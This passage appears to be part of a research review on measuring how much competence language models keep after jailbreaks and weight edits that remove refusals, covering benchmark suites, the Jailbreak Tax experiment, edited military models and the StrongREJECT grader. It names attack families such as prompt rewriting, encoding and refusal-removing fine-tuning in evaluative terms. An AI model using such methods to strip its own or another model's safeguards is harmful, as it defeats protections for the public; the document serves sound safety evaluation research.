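The published figures fit this account. Hossain and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 between the change on MMLU-Pro and the changes on five other capability tests, including MBPP. In Young's table of 42 models, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and MBPP changes is only about 0.06. Most of the attacks in Hossain and colleagues' framework retrain the model, and more than half of their 48 combinations lowered its MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. Young kept only edits that had little effect on the first token of a reply, and none of his 42 models lost 10%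 on MMLU-Pro. Noise in these small changes also pulls his correlation towards zero.

The 79% to 89% figure is also a weak defense of a small suite because it describes what happens to other tests when MMLU-Pro falls. An attack paper that reports a small drop needs evidence about what happens to them when a benchmark holds steady, which can be very different. Suppose that, of 48 attacked models, programming falls in 23 of the 28 that got worse on MMLU-Pro and in 8 of the 20 that did not. A fall on MMLU-Pro would then be a reliable sign of damage to programming, with an 82% chance that programming had fallen too, but a steady score would still leave a 40% chance.

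One decent benchmark is usually enough to recognise a badly damaged model, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is undamaged, which is what attack papers use benchmarks to show. The five-benchmark suite may be even weaker evidence than MMLU-Pro, because its questions are easier and require no written reasoning. This is a guess, since none of these three studies ran the suite alongside the harder tests.

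### Using a benchmark as a filter

Hossain and colleagues also use MMLU-Pro to decide which attacks to count. For most combinations of an attack and a model, they tried 40 settings and discarded any that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value. Of the rest, they kept the one with the highest harmfulness score. The setting they kept could therefore lower Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to about 53%.

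The rule matters because the setting with the highest harmfulness score sometimes also badly damages the model. When the researchers raised the limit to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most clearly for two small Qwen models. With no limit, their search chose the setting mentioned earlier, which reduced Qwen3-8B to 18% accuracy. Guessing among ten options would give 10%, so the model had kept only about a sixth of its above-chance performance. They doubt that such a model would help an attacker much, however often it complies.

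The filter works well against this kind of collapse, but it can miss selective damage. The OLMo-2-32B model that lost 13.2 points on MBPP, 30% of its original score, lost less than 1% on MMLU-Pro, so it would pass easily. Gemma-4-31B with the corrected variant lost 11.3% on MMLU-Pro and would narrowly fail. If it had lost 1.2 points less, it would have passed despite severe damage to its programming ability.

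The search can also favour settings that passed by luck. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so the measured drop has a standard error of about 1.3 points if 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. A setting that really lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 7 points could quite easily show a drop below the 5.9-point limit, and trying 40 settings makes it more likely that at least one will pass this way. Retesting the chosen model on new questions would remove most of this bias.

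### Long outputs and agent tasks

Evidence on long outputs is limited. In his 2026 study, Young checked replies of up to 512 tokens, less than a page of text, for empty, repetitive or unreadable output. At most 0.6% of replies failed the check in any original model or any of the 42 modified ones. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but about two-thirds of the modified models' non-refusing replies hit the length limit and were cut off. The check also doesn't detect whether a fluent reply contradicts itself or wanders off the subject.

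Young also turned off the models' reasoning mode. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and an edit could disrupt that reasoning without affecting short replies. But a model that reasons at length also has more chances to catch its own mistakes.

The evidence is even thinner for agents, models that work through a task by using tools and acting on the results. Before-and-after scores on long agent tasks are hard to find, and none of the studies described so far provides any. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) comes closest. It changed models' internal refusal signal and then counted how often they used the tools they were given. In one experiment, it treated any tool call on a harmless request as completing the task. A count like this can show that a model still writes usable tool calls, but not whether it picks the right tool or finishes a job that takes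 thirty calls.

A small loss of accuracy per step can cause a large loss on long tasks. An agent that must get 50 steps right in a row succeeds 61% of the time with 99% accuracy per step, but 36% of the time with 98%. No benchmark in the suite could reliably detect a one-point loss on its own. The 50-step calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since an agent can often retry a failed step, but results on one-step questions still may not carry over to tasks with many steps.

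Changes in judgement could also matter more to an agent. In the stock-prediction study described earlier, Fafuła found that the modified models justified their decisions at greater length and expressed less uncertainty when they criticised their own reasoning. An agent rereads its own notes as it works, so overconfident notes might lead it to skip checks. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Fafuła's models only made single predictions, with no later steps.

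### A wider test set, in order of cost

The easiest addition is to read the replies the models have already written. When one defence cut a model's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 8%, Hossain and colleagues read its replies and found that it was repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, it still scored 8%, and many replies repeated the same word or list over and over. Reading twenty or thirty replies from each model is enough to notice a fault this common.

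The next five tests are the ones Young used in 2026. The table orders them by the most text a model could write in one run, a rough guide to how much compute each test needs. The detectable drop assumes a 10% flip rate and, as before, an 80% chance of detection.

| Test | Questions | Maximum output | Detectable drop | Damage it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.17 million tokens | 6.1 points | Errors in writing short programs |
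| GSM8K | 500 | 0.26 million | 3.5 | Errors that build up over several steps |
| MBPP | 500 | 0.51 million | 3.5 | Errors in basic programming |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.69 million | 3.4 | Ignoring instructions about form and length |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 2.05 million | 2.5 | Loss of advanced knowledge and written reasoning |

HumanEval runs quickly but is too small to use alone. If an evaluator can run only two of these tests, GSM8K and MBPP are probably the best choice, since each exposed a large loss that multiple-choice scores understated or missed. Running all five of these tests is still practical. Young's 90 evaluation jobs took 33.8 hours on machines with one graphics processor, or about 23 minutes each, and most of that time also covered his refusal tests or other work. In 2025, he needed four to six hours per model for MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K on slower processors. Computing time is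 therefore a poor reason to run only the five short tasks.

With more benchmarks, an average dilutes a selective loss even further, so the max-drop test becomes more useful.

The remaining additions cost more:

1. **Reasoning mode.** The evaluator repeats GSM8K and MMLU-Pro with reasoning turned on, or uses harder mathematics if the original model gets nearly everything right. This could reveal a model that loses its thread in a long chain of reasoning. Each answer may be many times longer, so the length limit has to be generous.
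2. **Long documents.** The model answers questions that require combining two facts from different parts of a long text. This could reveal damage to its ability to keep track of distant information. With 200 questions and documents of 50,000 tokens, each model has to read 10 million tokens.
3. **Long writing.** Both models write reports or stories of about 2,000 words from the same harmless prompts. Readers or a judge model compare the results without knowing which model wrote which. This could reveal repetition, contradictions and loss of structure. People's time makes it expensive, and a judge model needs checking against at least some human ratings.
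4. **Agent tasks.** Both models use tools to complete the same jobs in an isolated computer environment, such as fixing a fault in a large program. The evaluator scores the finished work and attempts each job several times, because one early choice can change everything that follows. This could reveal poor planning, misuse of tools and failure to recover from mistakes.

Agent tasks are the most realistic test on this list and also one of the noisiest. With 100 tasks and a 20% flip rate, running each task once would reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more. But because errors build up over many steps, even slightly worse performance at each step could cause a drop that large.

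## Measuring competence on requests the model used to refuse

The capability tests described so far contain only questions that the original model would answer. The danger of an attack comes from the questions the model used to refuse, and an attacked model could answer those badly while still doing well at school science and programming.

There are reasons to expect a model's competence on requests it used to refuse to differ from its competence on harmless ones. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, so a model may know little about a subject it refuses to discuss. People who edit models also often choose settings that leave replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged, as Young did with his limit on divergence, so we would expect the least damage on those prompts.

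Willingness is whether the model answers at all, and competence is how good its answers are. For questions with a right answer,

share of requests answered correctly = share answered × share of answers that are correct

The attack success rate measures only how often the model answers. Suppose one attack gets a model to answer 90% of requests, but only half of those answers are correct. Another gets it to answer 60%, and 85% of those answers are correct. The second attack has a lower success rate but produces correct answers to 51% of all requests, compared with 45% for the first.

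Competence is hard to measure on harmful requests. Judging the attacked model's answers takes expertise that most researchers lack, and the original model refused the requests, so it gave no answers for comparison.

### The Jailbreak Tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless subjects. Their experiment has four steps:

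1. Score a model on questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, and competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty.
2. Make the model refuse the subject, either with a standing instruction or by training it on nearly 10,000 examples. With either method, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 95% of the arithmetic problems.
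3. Bypass the refusal with one of eight methods.
4. Find the share of correct answers among the questions that the model now answers, and compare it with the score from step 1.

The jailbreak tax is the relative loss:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy on answered questions after the bypass) / accuracy before refusal training

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the arithmetic problems. Suppose that after a bypass it answers 800 of the 1,000 problems and gets 600 right. Its accuracy on answered problems is 75%, so the tax (the fraction of original accuracy lost) is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or 20%. Counting the 200 refusals as wrong answers would raise the tax to 36%, but that figure would combine unwillingness to answer with lost competence.

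Leaving out the refusals can understate the loss, because the answered questions may be unusually easy. If the original model had solved 98% of those 800 problems, the real loss would be 23%. Scoring the original model on the same 800 problems would correct this. The risk is greatest for methods that rarely get an answer, and one method with almost no measured loss got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

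The tax also doesn't correct for guessing. A model that originally scored 79.2% on the biology questions and then guessed at random among four options would have a tax of only 68%, whereas on arithmetic the tax can approach 100%.

### What the experiment found

The accuracy loss varied widely between methods. The largest loss came from having a second language model rewrite the request, which lowered accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms. On school arithmetic, that means a drop from 94% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to answer again caused almost no loss, and neither did simply telling it to ignore its standing instruction. These two results show that the refusal training had not destroyed the model's ability.

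Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a method succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and the larger models did no better. The loss also did not rise steadily with problem difficulty. The most damaging method removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it did even more harm on school arithmetic.

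Artificial refusals might behave differently from real ones, so "The Jailbreak Tax" also reworded arithmetic problems to mention crimes, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without any extra training. The baseline used versions about things like mythical creatures, to account for the effect of strange wording. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. This drop was smaller than the one measured with artificial refusals, but it shows that accuracy also falls without them.

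### Prompt attacks and weight edits

The 92% figure is weak evidence about safety-removal attacks, because seven of the eight methods change the prompt rather than the weights. Rewriting a question can remove a detail the model needs to solve it, while a weight edit leaves the question intact but can damage the model's ability to answer it.

Fine-tuning, the only method in the experiment that changes the weights, caused little capability loss. This gives some support to the claim that such attacks do little harm, but Nikolić and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary questions and answers from the refused subject, so it practised the skill they were about to test. An attacker who trains a model on something else would not give it that practice. The refusals they removed were also a small, recent addition to the model's training, and refusals that a developer has built in more thoroughly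 may be harder to remove without reducing capability.

In a later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about larger models. They tested 28 prompt attacks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% under the best attack.

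The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. In the newer study, 19 of the 28 attacks encoded the question, and the stronger models could read codes that the weaker ones could not. But greater ability can't restore information that rewriting has removed.

Zhu and colleagues also found that losses tended to be larger when an attack added more text to the prompt (rank correlation of 0.69). Weight edits add no text, so they avoid this source of damage.

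The losses were larger on tasks that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a subset of the attacks lowered performance by 40% on average. That test used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, so unwillingness can't explain the loss. For the main tests, the researchers had to assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

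### Evidence from edited models

Dombrowski and colleagues address the question more directly. They removed refusals by changing the model's weights, then tested its knowledge related to dangerous subjects. Accuracy on their multiple-choice biology questions barely changed. They scored these questions by log-likelihood, so a refusal could not lower the result, but the model also did not have to write an explanation.

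A judge model typically rated the fine-tuned models' written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals'. The gap was smaller for larger models. Direct weight editing caused little or no loss of quality. The multiple-choice scores did not reflect the damage from fine-tuning.

Dombrowski and colleagues' safety-gap calculation multiplies compliance by accuracy. This works only if the model is about as competent on the dangerous requests it now answers as on the harmless proxy questions. They acknowledge that if it is worse at those requests, the product overstates the danger. They know of no public benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

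In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured competence in a subject that models actually refuse, which few studies do. They edited a military version of GPT-OSS-20B at many strengths. They measured willingness on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, and competence on ten other military tests with known answers. The table gives results for four of the strengths, with changes relative to the score before the edit.

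| Sensitive questions answered | Ten military tests | Seven general tests | ARC-Challenge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −1.1% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −1.5% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −1.4% |
| 82.7% (strongest edit) | −34.2% | −10.3% | −10.6% |

With the mildest of these edits, the model answered most of the sensitive questions and lost little on any of the tests. Raising the share it answered from 70% to 93% caused much larger losses. At 93%, the military scores fell by 14.3%, ten times the relative loss on ARC-Challenge, so an attack paper that relied on ARC-Challenge would have missed most of the damage.

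This doesn't prove that the edit specifically harmed performance on the refused subject. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science benchmark, fell by 11.8% at the same setting, so the military scores may have fallen because those tests were hard. The model had also learned some of its military knowledge in later training, and an edit might disturb that knowledge more easily. A control edit would help separate these explanations. FitzGerald and colleagues read answers that had become wrong and found that the reasoning was as long as usual but contained more mistakes.

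The model's answers to the 221 sensitive questions were not checked for correctness, so the 93.1% measures only its willingness to answer. The military tests serve as a proxy for its competence on those questions.

### Grading the harmful answers themselves

The alternative is to have a judge model rate the quality of each answer to a harmful request. The best-known grader of this kind is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because other graders gave credit to useless answers. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is rescaled to between 0 and 1:

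score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated lowest on both scales.

Souly and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT grader with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while scores based on matching refusal phrases were 0.48 higher.

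They also ran two experiments to measure competence separately from refusal. In one, they applied 37 prompt attacks to a model that already answered harmful requests, so any change in its score had to come from the quality of its answers. In the other, they applied the attacks to harmless MMLU questions. In both, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to lower quality the most. Nikolić and colleagues later failed to find this link.

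StrongREJECT is now commonly used to test edited models. Hossain and colleagues use it to score harmfulness, and pair that score with a limit on lost utility.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. A bread recipe with the right ingredients, clear steps and ten times too much salt is specific and reads well, but the bread is inedible. A judge would have to notice the wrong quantity, and may lack the knowledge to do so on a specialised subject. An edited model that has lost some knowledge but still writes fluently could produce many such answers.

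Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested graders on 154 answers from models that were allowed to refuse but chose to give a harmful-looking answer with deliberate errors. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of these answers as successes. A plain judge model accepted 57.8%, and giving it web search hardly helped. Nobody checked each answer separately, so some may have been correct anyway.

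They then took 137 harmless how-to guides and put some of the steps in an order that could not work. StrongREJECT had accepted 136 of the original guides, and reordering the steps changed its verdict on only about two of them.

Their own grader splits an answer into steps and checks the steps and their order against web sources. It still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers with one judge model and 18.2% with another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of judge. The method is also slow, taking about nine hours to grade 1,000 answers at a cost of about $200, and it can pass instructions too vague to follow.

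When they applied it to answers that four earlier datasets had labelled as successful attacks, it rejected 22% to 51% of the answers in three datasets and none in the fourth. Nobody has established whether the rejections or the original labels are correct in each case.

StrongREJECT can also be too strict. On the data in *JailMeter* (2026), it recognised only 25.7% of the successful attacks, apparently because its highly abstract criteria made the judge cautious. Since the same grader can be far too lenient on one set of answers and far too strict on another, its score should not be the only evidence that a modified model is competent.

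*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares each answer with a reference answer and puts incorrect and unhelpful answers in separate categories. This is more informative than a single score, but it depends on the reference answer being correct, and that answer also comes from a language model.

### Applying the known-answer design to a weight edit

Using questions with known answers avoids most of these difficulties, and an evaluator can adapt the 2025 design to a safety-removal attack. The evaluator trains an open-weight model to refuse school mathematics problems and then applies the attack. The evaluator scores the attacked model and the original model, from before the refusal training, on the problems that the attacked model answers. The evaluator has to apply a control edit to the original model, because a model that still refuses gives no answers to score.

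The refusal would still be artificial. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would provide the missing baseline for real refusals. Researchers could then compare the two models on sensitive subjects where answers can be checked reliably, such as computer security.
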